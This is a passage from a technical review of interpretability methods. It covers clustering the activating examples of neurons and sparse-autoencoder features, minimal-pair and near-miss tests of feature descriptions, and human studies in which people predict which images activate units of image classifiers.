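4. Turn the five labels into vectors and average the similarity of all ten pairs. This is the polysemanticity score. Confusingly, a low score means that the feature is polysemantic.

OpenAI had earlier listed one neuron in GPT-2 XL as "possibly monosemantic", but its PRISM labels include quantities and time periods, personal experiences or opinions, and indefinite articles. For another feature, almost every label mentions units of time, so its five clusters seem to be parts of a single meaning.

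One of the paper's co-authors also labeled the clusters of six features without seeing Gemini's labels, and rated how varied each feature's clusters were. The ratings correlated strongly with the polysemanticity score, but six features and one rater are not much evidence. The rater also saw the same clusters as Gemini, so the agreement doesn't show that the clusters were right.

### Why the best of five descriptions scores so well

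To test a label, Kopf and colleagues asked Gemini to write ten texts that fit it and compared them with 1,000 unrelated texts. The score, AUC, is the probability that the feature's average activation is higher on one of Gemini's texts than on an unrelated one, so guessing gives 0.5. They scored about 60 features per model and compared PRISM with methods that write one description per feature, using OpenAI's GPT-Explain for GPT-2 XL and Output-Centric for the other models.

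| Tested on | PRISM, best of five | PRISM, mean of five | Single description |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.85 | 0.65 | 0.64 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.71 | 0.52 | 0.55 |
| GPT-2 Small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma 2 SAE features | 0.54 | 0.43 | 0.58 |

PRISM scores much higher than GPT-Explain in the best-of-five column, partly because taking the highest of five scores raises the result even if the labels are worthless. A label unrelated to the feature should score 0.5, but with only ten written texts, chance typically moves the score by about 0.09 in either direction. The best of five such labels would therefore average about 0.61.

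Kopf and colleagues ran two sanity checks on GPT-2 XL that show the same effect. When they had Gemini label clusters of random sentences, the best of five labels scored 0.68 and the mean was 0.54. When they shuffled real labels between features, the best scored 0.65 and the mean was 0.52. The best label for random sentences did at least as well as GPT-Explain's real description, which scored 0.64.

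PRISM's labels contain real information, because they beat the random-sentence labels on both measures. But a typical PRISM label is about as good as GPT-Explain's single label. The benchmark could show an advantage for PRISM only if GPT-Explain also got five attempts.

Even then, it wouldn't show whether five labels describe a feature more fully than one, which is the reason for having five. The best-of-five score uses only one label, and the mean averages scores that each label gets separately. A better test would have a reader see all five labels and predict which new texts activate the feature. A label for a real second meaning would then help the reader recognise texts that the first label misses.

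The benchmark suggests that the pool of excerpts can be wider. When Kopf and colleagues drew excerpts from the top 25% instead of the top 1%, the best-of-five score for GPT-2 XL was still 0.85. With excerpts from the bottom 25%, it fell to 0.69, about the same as for random sentences.

### Grouping by what the neuron reads

PRISM compares whole excerpts, including everything in them that the neuron ignores. Foote (2024), in *Tackling Polysemanticity with Neuron Embeddings*, compares only what the neuron uses. A neuron multiplies each number in its incoming vector h by a weight and adds up the products. Foote keeps the separate products as a vector, the neuron embedding:

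e = h ⊙ w

The symbol ⊙ means multiplying the two vectors entry by entry. Suppose a neuron has the weights (2, 1, 0), and the three incoming numbers represent lateness, quantity, and whether the topic is transport (positive) or nature (negative):

| Text | Incoming vector | Neuron embedding | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| The train is late. | (3, 0, 5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
| The swallows are late. | (3, 0, −5) | (6, 0, 0) | 6 |
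| The train has twelve coaches. | (0, 6, 5) | (0, 6, 0) | 6 |

All three texts activate the neuron equally. The incoming vector for the late train is similar to the one for the long train (cosine similarity 0.55) but not to the one for the late swallows (−0.47). The neuron embeddings of the two late texts are identical and have nothing in common with that of the long train, so the embeddings group the texts correctly for this neuron.

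Foote applied this to GPT-2 Small, collecting up to 100 examples per neuron that reached at least 75% of its maximum activation. The clustering starts with each example in its own group and keeps merging the closest groups until those left are too far apart. One neuron had six clusters, two of which were about numbers of events and lay close together. For another neuron, examples of a common meaning outnumbered those of a rare one by almost 50 to 1. Because of the 100-example limit, the rare meaning had at most two examples, which could reflect a real second meaning or just be oddities. A reader would probably have missed them in a list.

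Across the whole model, neuron embeddings gave tighter and more widely separated clusters than the incoming vectors alone. The median distance within clusters was 0.21, compared with 0.31 for the incoming vectors, and the distance between clusters was 0.73, compared with 0.63. Foote didn't test whether the clusters help anyone predict what a neuron does.

*PURE* (Dreyer, Purelku and colleagues, 2024) uses a similar method for images. It groups the 100 images that activate a neuron most strongly by how much each unit in the layer below contributed to the activation. For one neuron, this separated lipsticks from wild boars. Another neuron responded to vegetation on the horizon. Comparing its images by the layer's overall activity made some look unrelated because they also contained boats or aeroplanes, which had little to do with this neuron. Grouping by contributions produced groups of more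 similar images than grouping by overall activity, as measured with a separate image model, CLIP.

### Splitting explanations

*NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) groups statements about the texts instead of the texts. GPT-4o reads a neuron's strongest examples and drafts several broad explanations, then splits them into single conditions, such as "this neuron activates when the '#' symbol appears in a comment". A clustering program groups similar conditions and keeps the most central one from each group. GPT-4o then revises each of these for up to five rounds. In each round it writes eight candidates, and a second model uses each one to predict the neuron's activations on other texts. The method selects the candidate whose predictions correlate best with the real activations.

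Liu and colleagues tested 200 neurons in each of four layers of three models. Revision raised the correlation in all twelve cases, by between 0.05 and 0.10. In the middle of Llama 3.1 8B, for example, it rose from 0.33 to 0.39. The baseline was the same system without revision, so the result supports the feedback step but does not show whether splitting a neuron into several meanings helps. Choosing the best of eight candidates can also inflate a score, as PRISM's best of five can, unless the final test uses texts that were not used to make the choice.

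The printed examples suggest that the splitting is unreliable. For one neuron, the drafts mention calculation, the beginnings of comments in code, and faulty code. None of the six final explanations mentions calculation, and two describe the start of a comment in slightly different words. Perhaps calculation was a mistake in the first draft, but the clustering step doesn't use activations, so it couldn't have tested this.

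### Choosing the number of groups

| Method | What it groups | How it sets the number | Groups per unit or feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nguyen and colleagues | images | fixed | 10 |
| Dreyer and colleagues | images | fixed | 2 in the main tests |
| Kopf and colleagues | text excerpts | fixed | 5 |
| Foote | active tokens | maximum distance | varies |
| Liu and colleagues | statements in explanations | density | 2.2 to 5.5 on average |

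With the number of clusters fixed at five, k-means will split the examples of a feature with one meaning into five clusters and merge some of the meanings of a feature with eight. The polysemanticity score can partly correct for the splitting, because clusters that share a meaning should get similar labels, as they did for units of time, but it can't correct for the merging.

K-means is also bad at isolating rare meanings, even when it has enough clusters. Its objective is to minimize the total squared distance between examples and their cluster centres, so large groups count for more. For example, a feature might have 980 examples of a common meaning and 20 of a rare one, to be divided into two clusters. If the common examples have a normal spread along one direction, splitting them in half gives a lower total than isolating the rare ones, unless the rare meaning is more than about 5.6 standard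 deviations away. After such a split, the rare examples are grouped with one half of the common ones.

Density-based clustering groups examples that are packed closely together, so it doesn't need the number of groups in advance. *DUNE* (Bağcı, Schiele and colleagues, 2026) uses it to group image regions by the same kind of products as Foote. One unit in an image model separated into two groups and another into four. However, these methods need a minimum group size and leave isolated examples out of every group, so they may discard a meaning that has only two examples. Foote's distance limit would keep those two, along with any junk that is far from everything else.

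Each setting changes how many meanings a feature appears to have. Liu and colleagues count about five meanings per neuron in Llama and just over two in Gemma and Qwen, but this gap may be due as much to how GPT-4o phrased the drafts as to the models themselves. A dashboard could show how the groups merge as the distance limit rises, as Foote's diagrams do, so the reader can see which groups are nearly the same.

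### Topics, syntax and broad concepts

Clustering can group examples wrongly even when it produces the right number of groups. Text embeddings tend to separate examples by topic, as with the doubled percent sign, so PRISM might split the examples for a neuron that responds to indefinite articles into five groups by subject. Brackets around the active tokens could still let the labelling model detect that all five groups have the same cause, but the clustering obscures it.

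*Circuit Insights* (Golimblevskaia, Jain and colleagues, 2025) raises this objection and groups texts by the earlier features and attention heads that contributed to the activation. It studies transcoders, which resemble SAEs but imitate what a layer does instead of rebuilding its activity. For one feature, the texts in each cluster had something in common, but the activations alone showed no general pattern. When the team kept only the words that had contributed most, nearly all the examples fit one grammatical pattern, although the clusters differed in content. The feature responded to things that the text had already mentioned or had marked with words like "the", "this" or "former".

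A broad concept can also look like several narrow ones. The grocery-store neuron has ten clusters because the method always makes ten, but fruit, cashiers and shop fronts all belong to grocery stores. NeuronScope gives one Llama neuron three explanations: the town name "Rolla", towns known for particular institutions, and any populated place in the world. The third includes the other two, so these are three levels of generality rather than three meanings. The lateness feature would have the same problem, because its examples about trains, swallows and library books would fall into separate groups with dissimilar labels.

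Clustering alone can't determine whether a feature has several meanings or one broad one, because the distance between groups measures how different they are, not whether one rule covers them all. The reader can look for a description that fits every group, then test it on a new example that fits the description but belongs to none of the groups. For example, if a feature whose groups all involve lateness also activates on an overdue tax return, it probably has one broad meaning.

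### Which problems apply to SAE features

Hidden second meanings are mainly a problem with neurons, since SAEs are designed to separate them, but SAE features can still have them. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders for Monosemantic Representation* (2025) compared the units that respond most to different subjects. Fewer units were shared between subjects in SAEs than in the original model, and fewer in SAEs with about 65,000 features than in those with 16,000, but some overlap remained. A shared feature might have several meanings, or it might respond to something that occurs in every text, such as a full stop.

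*Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) tested more than 600 SAEs by asking a language model to rank three texts by how strongly they activate a feature, given the feature's description. The model ranked them correctly 61.8% of the time for the quarter of features that contribute the most to total activation, and 64.1% of the time for the rest. Guessing would be correct 17% of the time. The gap is small, and features can be hard to describe for reasons other than having several meanings, but researchers are most likely to encounter the features in that top quarter.

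A fixed number of clusters is worse for SAE features than for neurons. If most SAE features have one meaning, dividing each feature's examples into five clusters will mostly separate examples that mean the same thing. Golimblevskaia and colleagues let the number vary and found an average of 1.05 clusters per feature in the first layer of Gemma 2 2B and 4.5 in layer 7. They take the higher figure as a sign of polysemanticity, but warn that their settings can split one meaning into several clusters.

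PRISM's averaging over 512 tokens also works poorly for SAE features. A feature that is active on one token in 100,000 appears in at most about 0.5% of excerpts, so at least half of the top 1% would be texts on which it never activates. Kopf and colleagues' formula for AUC also counts ties as failures, and a sparse feature will often tie because it is inactive on both texts. This may be why the mean for Gemma fell below 0.5, and it weakens their conclusion that neurons are easier to interpret than SAE features.

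Neuron embeddings can be computed for an SAE feature from its input weights, but Foote tried this only on a toy network that reads handwritten digits. In a language model, rotating the internal activity and the feature's weights together would leave every activation the same, but it would change the element-by-element products that make up the embedding, and so could change the groups. The contributions from earlier features that Golimblevskaia and colleagues use don't change under such a rotation. They look like the better basis for grouping the examples of SAE features, provided that the method can also return a single group.

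## Minimal pairs and near misses as tests of a feature's boundary

The grouped snippets of the lateness feature might suggest a single description, "things that happen after they were due", but they can't show where the feature stops activating, because all of them activate it. Finding that boundary requires texts that closely resemble the activating ones and differ from them in a known way.

### From arches to contrast sets

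Patrick Winston introduced near misses in his 1970 doctoral thesis, which presented a program that learned what an arch is. The program described a structure as a set of parts and relations, such as "two bricks stand upright" and "a third brick lies on top of them". A single example doesn't indicate which of these relations an arch needs, so the program started by keeping them all. Winston then gave it the same three bricks with the third lying on the ground, marked as not an arch. Only one relation had changed, so the program recorded that the uprights must support the top. A near miss with the uprights pushed together added the rule that they must not touch. An arch with a wedge on top loosened the description by showing that the top part need not be a brick.

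This works reliably only if the near miss differs from an arch in a single respect. If the third brick is on the ground and the uprights also touch, either change could explain why the structure isn't an arch, and the program has no way to determine which.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell (2017) turned the search for a small change into a calculation in *Counterfactual Explanations Without Opening the Black Box*. For an input x and a wanted outcome y′, their method looks for a new input x′ that minimises

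λ(f(x′) − y′)² + d(x, x′)

The first part is small when the model's output f(x′) is close to the wanted outcome, and the second is small when x′ is close to the original input. The method raises λ until the output is close enough. The distance d is the sum of the changes in all the properties, each divided by how much that property usually varies. This tends to leave most properties unchanged. For example, an applicant who was refused a loan might learn that they would have got it with an income of £45,000 instead of £30,000 and everything else the same.

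For a feature, f would be the activation and y′ would be zero. An income can change by a pound at a time, but a text changes by whole words, so a program usually has to propose edits and measure the activation after each one. The number of changed words is also a crude distance, since adding "not" changes only one word but can reverse the meaning.

In *Evaluating Models' Local Decision Boundaries via Contrast Sets*, Gardner and colleagues (2020) made such edits by hand. Experts slightly altered test items from ten language datasets, usually in ways that changed the correct answer. For example, they might change a few words in a favourable film review to make it unfavourable. Models scored up to 25% lower on the edited items, which suggests that some of their success on the originals came from shortcuts. A feature's description can also succeed on ordinary snippets because of a shortcut. In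 one respect, contrast sets are easier to build for features, because the measured activation provides the right answer for an edited text and nobody has to decide it.

### Four minimal pairs for one text feature

Suppose the lateness feature has an activation of 8.8 on "The train is late." Each of these edits changes one aspect of that sentence (the activations are invented):

| What changes | Edited text | Activation |
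|---|---|---|
| Word | The train is delayed. | 8.1 |
| Topic | The rent is late. | 7.9 |
| Syntax | Is the train late? | 0 |
| Position | We had breakfast. The train is late. | 8.6 |

The feature can activate without the word "late", the topic of transport or a position at the start of the text. But it is inactive on the question, even though "late" is still the fourth word. If all the top examples were statements, a reader could study hundreds of them without learning this.

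A better description might be "statements that something is late". However, the edit also removed "is" from just before "late", so the feature might depend on that verb being there. Testing "I doubt that the train is late" would help to decide, because it restores the verb without stating that the train is late. Winston's program had the same difficulty with edits that seem to make one change but actually make two.

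Most language models process text from left to right, so an edit can change the activation at a token only if it comes at that token or before it. At the word "late", a model's activations are identical in "The train is late" and "The train is late Victorian", because the first four words are the same.

Two texts on either side of a threshold are in theory enough to locate it only if the reader knows which property has the threshold. With a real feature, a reader needs at least one pair of texts for every property that might matter.

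### Inactive passages that activate a similar feature

Good near misses may already be in the corpus. *Automatically Interpreting Millions of Features in Large Language Models* proposes using the SAE's other features to find them. Each feature has a decoder direction, which the SAE adds to its reconstruction of the model's activity when the feature is active. Features with similar decoder directions often respond to related texts, partly because larger SAEs tend to split a broad feature into several narrow ones. For example, a feature for late trains might have a similar decoder direction to a feature for late payments. A passage that activates the late-payments feature but not the late-trains feature is a promising near miss for the latter.

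Random inactive passages make poor near misses because they rarely contain the relevant word. Paulo and colleagues didn't test their proposal, but Delisle and Tan have since used similar decoder directions to choose the harder inactive passages in their scoring.

In their test, a Qwen model and a Mistral model judge excerpts using each other's descriptions. The score is AUC, for which guessing gives 0.5. These are averages over eight models, with 100 randomly chosen features from each, and the range across the models is in brackets:

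| Model that wrote the descriptions | Random inactive passages | Harder inactive passages |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.79 (0.72–0.83) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |
| Mistral | 0.76 (0.70–0.79) | 0.68 (0.64–0.71) |

The score fell on harder passages for all eight models, whichever model wrote the descriptions. The average advantage over guessing shrank by between 30% and 40%. Many descriptions apparently identify a feature's general area but don't distinguish the feature from its neighbours.

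The choice of inactive passages can also change the result of a comparison between SAEs. Delisle and Tan mainly study massive activations, which are very large values in a few dimensions of a model's internal activity. These values make one direction dominate, so Delisle and Tan trained new SAEs with that direction removed. For the 100 most important features of GPT-2, with Mistral writing the descriptions, the score rose from 0.665 to 0.715 against random passages but fell slightly, from 0.629 to 0.619, against harder ones. The two SAEs have different neighbouring features, so their harder passages may not be equally hard, but the improvement depends on using the easier, random passages.

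Corpus passages have the advantage that people really wrote them. But a passage about a late payment differs from one about a late train in dozens of ways, so comparing them shows that some difference matters but not which one.

### Edited inputs and supposed reasoning features

Editing an activating text gives more control. It also lets researchers check claims about features that seem to represent something abstract, such as reasoning. Researchers often look for these features by comparing a model's activity on step-by-step solutions and on ordinary text, then keeping the features that differ most. But step-by-step solutions also have their own vocabulary, such as "First, I need to" and "Wait", so a feature found this way may respond to those phrases rather than to reasoning.

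In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) tested which of the two such features respond to. Their main experiments covered 14 combinations of a model, a layer and a collection of reasoning texts. For each, they selected the 100 features whose activations differed most between 1,000 reasoning texts and 1,000 ordinary ones, then tested those features in two stages.

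First, they inserted a few of each feature's most activating tokens or short phrases into ordinary text. Depending on the set-up, this raised the activation of 45% to 90% of the features by at least 0.2 standard deviations, which is a small increase, and of 23% to 66% by at least 0.8, which is conventionally a large effect.

They then took up to 20 of the remaining features from each set-up, 248 in all, and gave Gemini 3 Pro each one's strongest tokens and examples. Gemini guessed what the feature responded to and wrote two kinds of text:

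- ordinary text with the suspected pattern, which counted as a counterexample if its activation was more than half the maximum on the reasoning samples;
- paraphrases of the reasoning without the pattern, which counted if their activation was below 5% of that maximum.

Gemini wrote five examples of each kind per round, for up to ten rounds, and stopped early once it had three successes of each kind. It then used all the results to classify the feature. It classified none of the 248 features as reasoning features, and had high confidence in 236 of those judgments.

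One feature in Gemma 3 4B, a Google model, was strongly active on a solution to a problem about how many stickers Jane had left after giving away 4 of her 7. It was also strongly active on a text containing the words "I first comprehensively stocked the break room with fresh coffee beans". A paraphrase of the sticker problem without the first-person planning did not activate it. Gemini's explanation was that the feature responds to a style of narration that combines "I", words like "first" and "next", and adverbs such as "effectively" and "thoroughly".

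Ma and colleagues use an idealised calculation to explain why an SAE might favour vocabulary over reasoning. Suppose the activity on reasoning text has a constant part of length 1, produced by a cue such as "wait", and a varying part of length about 1 spread over 100 directions, so that each of its components is typically about 0.1. The SAE's penalty on activation shrinks every component towards zero by a fixed amount, say 0.2. The cue's component falls to 0.8, but about 95% of the small components become zero, leaving only about 1% of the varying part's squared length. The calculation assumes that the SAE already has ideal directions, so it illustrates a possible cause but isn't evidence that trained SAEs behave this way.

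The counterexamples seem easy to find, since 75% of the searches for which the paper gives figures ended within two rounds. But a search for three failures of each kind can't measure how often a feature fails on ordinary text, so a feature that tracks reasoning well there could be rejected because of a few contrived cases. Running the same search on features with known meanings, such as Bricken and colleagues' Arabic-script feature, would show how often it rejects good features.

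Some of the edited texts are also strange. People don't normally write about "comprehensively" stocking a break room, and in one set-up, inserting tokens usually worked best at the front of the text, where they don't form a sentence. A feature's response to such text may be a poor guide to its response to normal writing. Other counterexamples are more natural, such as a description of what tourists must do to reach a ruined temple, which strongly activated another supposed reasoning feature.

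A different problem is that paraphrasing the text about Jane's stickers may have removed some of the reasoning along with the style. The paraphrase states that subtracting the given amount yields the number remaining, which arguably reports a solution instead of working one out. The ordinary texts are therefore stronger evidence than the paraphrases, because stocking a break room plainly isn't a reasoning problem. Ma and colleagues also limit their conclusion to single features, since a model's reasoning could involve many features at once.

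### Texts written to fit or break a description

A language model can also write test texts from a description alone. *SAEExplainer* gives the example of a feature in Llama 3.1 8B that GPT-5 had described on Neuronpedia as third-person verbs ending in "-s". A sentence about an analyst who checks some figures and signs a report contains several such verbs, but the feature's activation on it was 0. SAEExplainer described the feature as film titles containing the word "Hates". A sentence with three invented titles of this kind produced an activation of 12.4, more than four times the highest stored on Neuronpedia.

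The analyst sentence is good evidence that the first description is too broad. The film sentence supports the second description less than it seems, because it contains a list of films, capitalised titles and three uses of "Hates", and any of these might be responsible. Testing "He hates Mondays" and a film title without "Hates" would help to show which one is.

Texts that fit a description can't show that it is too narrow, as when "dog" is used to describe a "pet" feature in Oikarinen and colleagues' example. Peter Wason demonstrated a similar mistake in people in 1960. He told participants that the numbers 2, 4, 6 followed a rule and let them find it by trying other sequences. Many guessed that the numbers rose by two, tried sequences like 8, 10, 12, and became confident when these followed the rule. The rule was actually any rising sequence, so to discover their mistake they had to try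 a sequence that broke their guess, such as 1, 2, 3. For a feature, the equivalent is a text that activates it but that the description excludes.

In SAEExplainer's training, a description that names only one dependable trigger of a feature could score as well as a complete one. The system generates several descriptions of a feature, and another model writes texts to fit each one. Training then teaches the system to prefer the description whose texts activated the feature most strongly over a plausible alternative whose texts did worse. The hard negatives here are the rejected descriptions rather than passages. The training does make descriptions more reliable. On one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they scored 46% on a measure of whether texts written from a description activate the feature, compared with 21% for Neuronpedia's default descriptions and 40% for Claude Sonnet 4.5's.

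*CE-Bench* (Gulko, Peng and Kumar, 2025) provides contrasting texts that researchers can use with any SAE. GPT-4.1 wrote 5,000 pairs of short stories about 1,000 subjects. One story in each pair presents the subject in an extreme form and the other presents its opposite. For each pair, the benchmark averages every feature's activation over each story and finds the largest difference between the two stories. The score combines this difference with a measure of how unusual the activations are for that subject, then subtracts a penalty based on the SAE's sparsity.

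The resulting ranking of 48 SAEs agreed with SAEBench, an established benchmark that uses a language model as judge, on 77% of pairs, compared with 50% expected by chance. The 77% may be somewhat overstated, because Gulko and colleagues chose the size of the penalty to maximise agreement. Without the penalty, agreement was 70%.

These stories contrast, but they aren't minimal pairs. In the example about computers, the first story describes a machine that maps the weather and designs molecules, the second describes a useless device in a dusty corner, and almost every word differs. A feature that separates the stories might respond to computing power, scientific vocabulary, praise or dust. Among tens of thousands of features, some will probably respond very differently to almost any two stories. The benchmark may help researchers compare whole SAEs, as Gulko and colleagues intend, but it can't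 locate one feature's boundary.

### Agents that run their own experiments

An agent can choose each test after seeing the result of the last one. MAIA, from *A Multimodal Automated Interpretability Agent* (Rott Shaham, Schwettmann and colleagues, 2024), does this for units in vision models. It is a language model with tools for retrieving a unit's top images, generating new images and editing existing ones. Suppose all of a unit's top images show dogs on grass. The agent can generate an image of a dog on a beach, remove the dog from one of the originals, and compare the activations. MAIA's descriptions often predicted a unit's activations about as well as human experts' descriptions did.

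*SAGE*, which proposes and tests several explanations, applies a similar loop to SAE features. Ma and colleagues' procedure is more adversarial because it instructs the model to look for cases that break its own hypothesis. Without this instruction, an agent may make the same mistake as Wason's participants and keep testing texts that fit its hypothesis.

Edits can also fail without the agent noticing, as many of Gu and colleagues' edited images did. An agent should therefore measure the feature's activation on every edited input and, when the activation doesn't change, check that the edit made the intended change. The agent's log would then supply useful near misses for a dashboard, since each entry pairs a small change with its measured effect.

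### When a feature misses a text that it should respond to

If a text fits the description but doesn't activate the feature, the description may be too broad. Or the feature may be unreliable, responding to some examples of a concept and missing others that look just the same. A test based on a written description can't easily distinguish between the two.

*Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* avoids the problem by leaving out the description. GPT-4.1-mini reads 15 snippets that activate a feature, ten of them top examples, and writes ten similar ones. The feature's sensitivity is the proportion of new snippets that activate it. Among SAEs trained on one layer of Gemma 2 2B, average sensitivity was 0.92 to 0.94 for those with about 65,000 features and 0.85 to 0.87 for those with about a million. Sensitivity correlated only weakly (0.24) with automatic interpretability scores.

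The new snippets might have been poor imitations, so the team had people compare them with the originals without knowing where each one came from. The annotators, who included a member of the team, rated 79% of 62 generated snippets that had failed to activate their features "indistinguishable" from the activating examples, compared with 83% of 24 snippets that did activate the feature. Only one of the 62 seemed unrelated. For these features, at least, most failures don't seem to be caused by poor imitation. But a person may overlook a difference that the feature consistently depends on, such as whether the text is a statement or a question.

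Feature absorption is one known cause of unreliable features. SAE training favours using few features at a time, so a mathematics feature may stay inactive on texts about algebra because a separate algebra feature is already active. The SAEs in Delisle and Tan's main experiments also allow at most 64 active features per token, so a feature can be inactive only because 64 others were stronger.

Both effects complicate the use of similar features to find near misses. If the algebra feature is active on a passage and the mathematics feature isn't, the passage will look like a near miss for mathematics, although it is about mathematics. A dashboard that presented it as a near miss would correctly show that the mathematics feature was inactive, but it would mislead the reader about the model, which may still represent algebra as mathematics in some other way. Showing which similar feature was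 active would help the reader recognise such cases.

The pattern of failures is informative too. If the lateness feature misses every question about lateness, the description should specify statements. If it misses some examples about late buses but not others, and nobody can find a difference between them, a more complicated description won't help. It would be more honest to keep the description simple and report the feature's sensitivity beside it.

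Shortening a text can change whether it activates a feature. The sensitivity study excluded features if more than a tenth of their own examples stopped activating them once cut to ten tokens on either side of the active one. Together with a rule against rare features, this left only 2,061 of the 10,000 features sampled from the largest SAE. Anyone who edits a shortened snippet should first check that it still activates the feature. Otherwise, they might mistake an effect of the cut for an effect of the edit.

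## Experiments in which people predict what activates a unit

Most of the tests described so far used a language model to read the examples, but researchers in Tübingen, Germany, have run similar tests with people since 2020, using units in image classifiers. People who saw the images that activated a unit most strongly could usually recognise another image that activated it very strongly. They did much worse when the images were less extreme or when they had to judge which part of an image mattered.

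### Choosing between two images

Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020), in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, used a two-alternative forced-choice task with one unit per trial. In the standard display, nine reference images on the right of the screen activated the unit strongly and nine on the left activated it weakly. Two new images appeared in the middle, one from each end of the unit's activation range. Participants clicked on the one they expected to activate the unit strongly, rated their confidence, and then saw the right answer. They didn't have to name the feature, so no information was lost by putting the images into words.

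Guessing gives 50%. If someone knows the answer in a proportion k of the trials and guesses in the rest,

accuracy = k + (1 − k)/2.

An accuracy of 92% therefore corresponds to knowing the answer in 84% of trials, and an accuracy of 73% corresponds to knowing it in 46%. The correction is rough because people often have a hunch, but it helps when comparing tasks with different guessing rates.

The units were channels of GoogLeNet, an image classifier from 2014. In some trials the reference images were photographs, and in others they were synthetic images that a program had adjusted to activate the unit as much or as little as possible. The two new images were always photographs. The first experiment had 10 participants, all familiar with this kind of network, and covered 45 units. The second had 23 participants, 10 of them experts, and covered 80 units. It also varied the number and kind of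 reference images.

| Experiment | Reference images | Photographs | Synthetic images |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | nine strongest, nine weakest | 92% | 82% |
| Second | nine strongest, nine weakest | 91% | 72% |
| Second | one strongest | 73% | 64% |

Participants in the first experiment were close to 50% accurate without reference images. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of interpretability research, measures an explanation's usefulness as people's accuracy with it minus their accuracy without it. By that measure, the usefulness of the photographs was about 40 percentage points.

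Photographs also made people more confident than synthetic images did, and about 3.7 seconds faster when they answered correctly. The synthetic images activated the units roughly ten times as strongly, so stronger activation doesn't guarantee a better example. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of activation strength, because synthetic images also look strange. Borowski and colleagues tried stopping the image-generating program once its images activated a unit about as strongly as photographs do, but the resulting images hardly resembled anything.

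### More images or more contrast

Accuracy rose by 18 points when people saw nine strong and nine weak photographs instead of one strong photograph. The larger display gave them more examples and also showed them what the unit doesn't respond to. The second experiment tested these changes separately, using displays with nine strong images or with one strong and one weak image. Both changes tended to help, especially with photographs, but the written results give percentages only for the smallest and largest displays, so they don't show how much of the 18 points came from contrast. The benefit of adding weak images is consistent with the gains Gu and colleagues found when they gave their model reader low-activation images.

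Weak images can also help someone answer correctly without learning what the unit responds to. After the first experiment, a few participants said they had used a process of elimination. If one of the two new images obviously belonged with the weak references, they chose the other. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) gives an example in which the weak references make it easy to see that the unit isn't a corn detector. The paper describes a control experiment that replaces the strong references with images that carry almost no information about the feature. People should be right half the time in this control if the task measures only how well they understand the feature.

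The weak images in Borowski and colleagues' experiments aren't near misses either. The team measured activations before the step that replaces negative numbers with zero, so the weakest images had negative activations and could share a theme of their own. For some of the easiest units, the contrast between strong and weak images was between dogs and humans, or between food and cats.

SAE features don't have a weak end like this. They are exactly zero on nearly all text, so millions of snippets would tie for weakest. Nine random inactive snippets would rarely share a theme, so readers could learn little from them by elimination. Random inactive snippets may therefore help readers less than the contrasting examples in these experiments did. Near misses could be more useful than either, but the experiments didn't test them.

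### Why extreme test images are easy

The new test images were as extreme as the reference images. In displays with nine references of each kind, the weak test image was one of the 20 photographs, out of 50,000, that activated the unit least. The strong test image ranked between 91st and 110th for highest activation, within the top 0.22%.

For the lateness feature, a comparable test would ask people to choose between two texts, such as one about a delayed flight and a recipe for soup. Someone who thinks the feature means "transport delays" would get every such pair right. They would go wrong only on the swallows, the library book or the punctual train to Leeds, which a test built from extremes leaves out. People could therefore score 92% with a description that is much too narrow.

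Borowski and colleagues chose extreme images because they wanted to know how helpful the references could be at best. They expected experts to do better than laypeople, but found no significant difference. Participants did about as well on units picked at random as on units picked because they looked easy to interpret, which makes it less likely that the high scores depended on a favourable choice of units.

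For some units, people's accuracy depended heavily on which type of reference they saw. For one unit, nine of the ten participants in the first experiment chose correctly with photographs, but only four did with synthetic references. For another, the pattern was reversed. Borowski and colleagues suspect that the references in the difficult cases were too varied for people to see what they had in common. The varied snippets for the food feature caused a similar problem for Paulo and colleagues' language model.

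### Which part of the image matters

A person can recognise images that strongly activate a unit without knowing what in them causes the activation. In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested for this causal knowledge with a harder task. They took a photograph that strongly activated a unit and made two copies, each with a plain square covering about 16% of the image. They placed the square where it reduced the activation most in one copy and least in the other. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the unit more.

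In all, 323 crowd workers took part, and the analysis used 50 in each of five groups. Four groups saw nine reference images, all strongly activating, and the fifth saw none:

| Reference images | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| synthetic images | 67–68% |
| photographs, a mixture of photographs and synthetic images, or partly blurred photographs | 66–67% |
| none | 60% |

The references therefore raised accuracy by only 6 to 8 percentage points. If we correct for guessing, people knew the answer in about a third of the trials with references and about a fifth of those without.

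People were correct 60% of the time without references, which shows how much they can get right from general knowledge. A unit usually responds to something prominent in a photograph, so covering the main object tends to lower the activation more than covering a patch of sky. Zimmermann and colleagues tested two simple rules that use no information about the unit. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object was correct 63% of the time, and so was always choosing the copy whose square covered a more uniform area.

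Lack of effort doesn't seem to explain the low scores, since the two lead researchers scored only 1 to 6 points higher than the crowd workers on the same task. The team also repeated the original forced-choice task online, using some of the same units, and the 260 participants scored 84% with photographs and 65% with synthetic images. Crowd workers could evidently use reference photographs to tell which of two very different images activated a unit more. But the forced-choice task showed references that activated the unit weakly as well as strongly, so the two tasks differed in more than the question.

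More top examples wouldn't help much with this task. If all of a unit's top images show dogs' faces, the unit might respond to the eyes, the muzzle or the whole face, and its activation on an image with the eyes covered would help show which. The two copies in each trial are in effect a minimal pair, but participants had to predict how the unit would respond to them without having seen any other minimal pairs for that unit. The references for the five groups didn't include any covered images with their activations. A group that saw such images would have shown whether people learn things from minimal pairs that they don't learn from top examples.

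Some photographs were blurred everywhere except the square that best preserved the unit's activation. People who saw these did no better than people who saw ordinary photographs. This result is relevant to text dashboards, which also highlight part of each example. Their coloured tokens are more precise than a large square, but they show only where the feature is active, not which earlier words activated it.

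People probably know somewhat more than their accuracy on this task suggests. Its squares have a fixed size, so they can't isolate a small detail, and for some photographs the two copies had similar activations. People tended to do better when the activations differed more. Accuracy was high for one unit that seemed to respond to yellow and black, but close to 50% for many others.

### Harder test images

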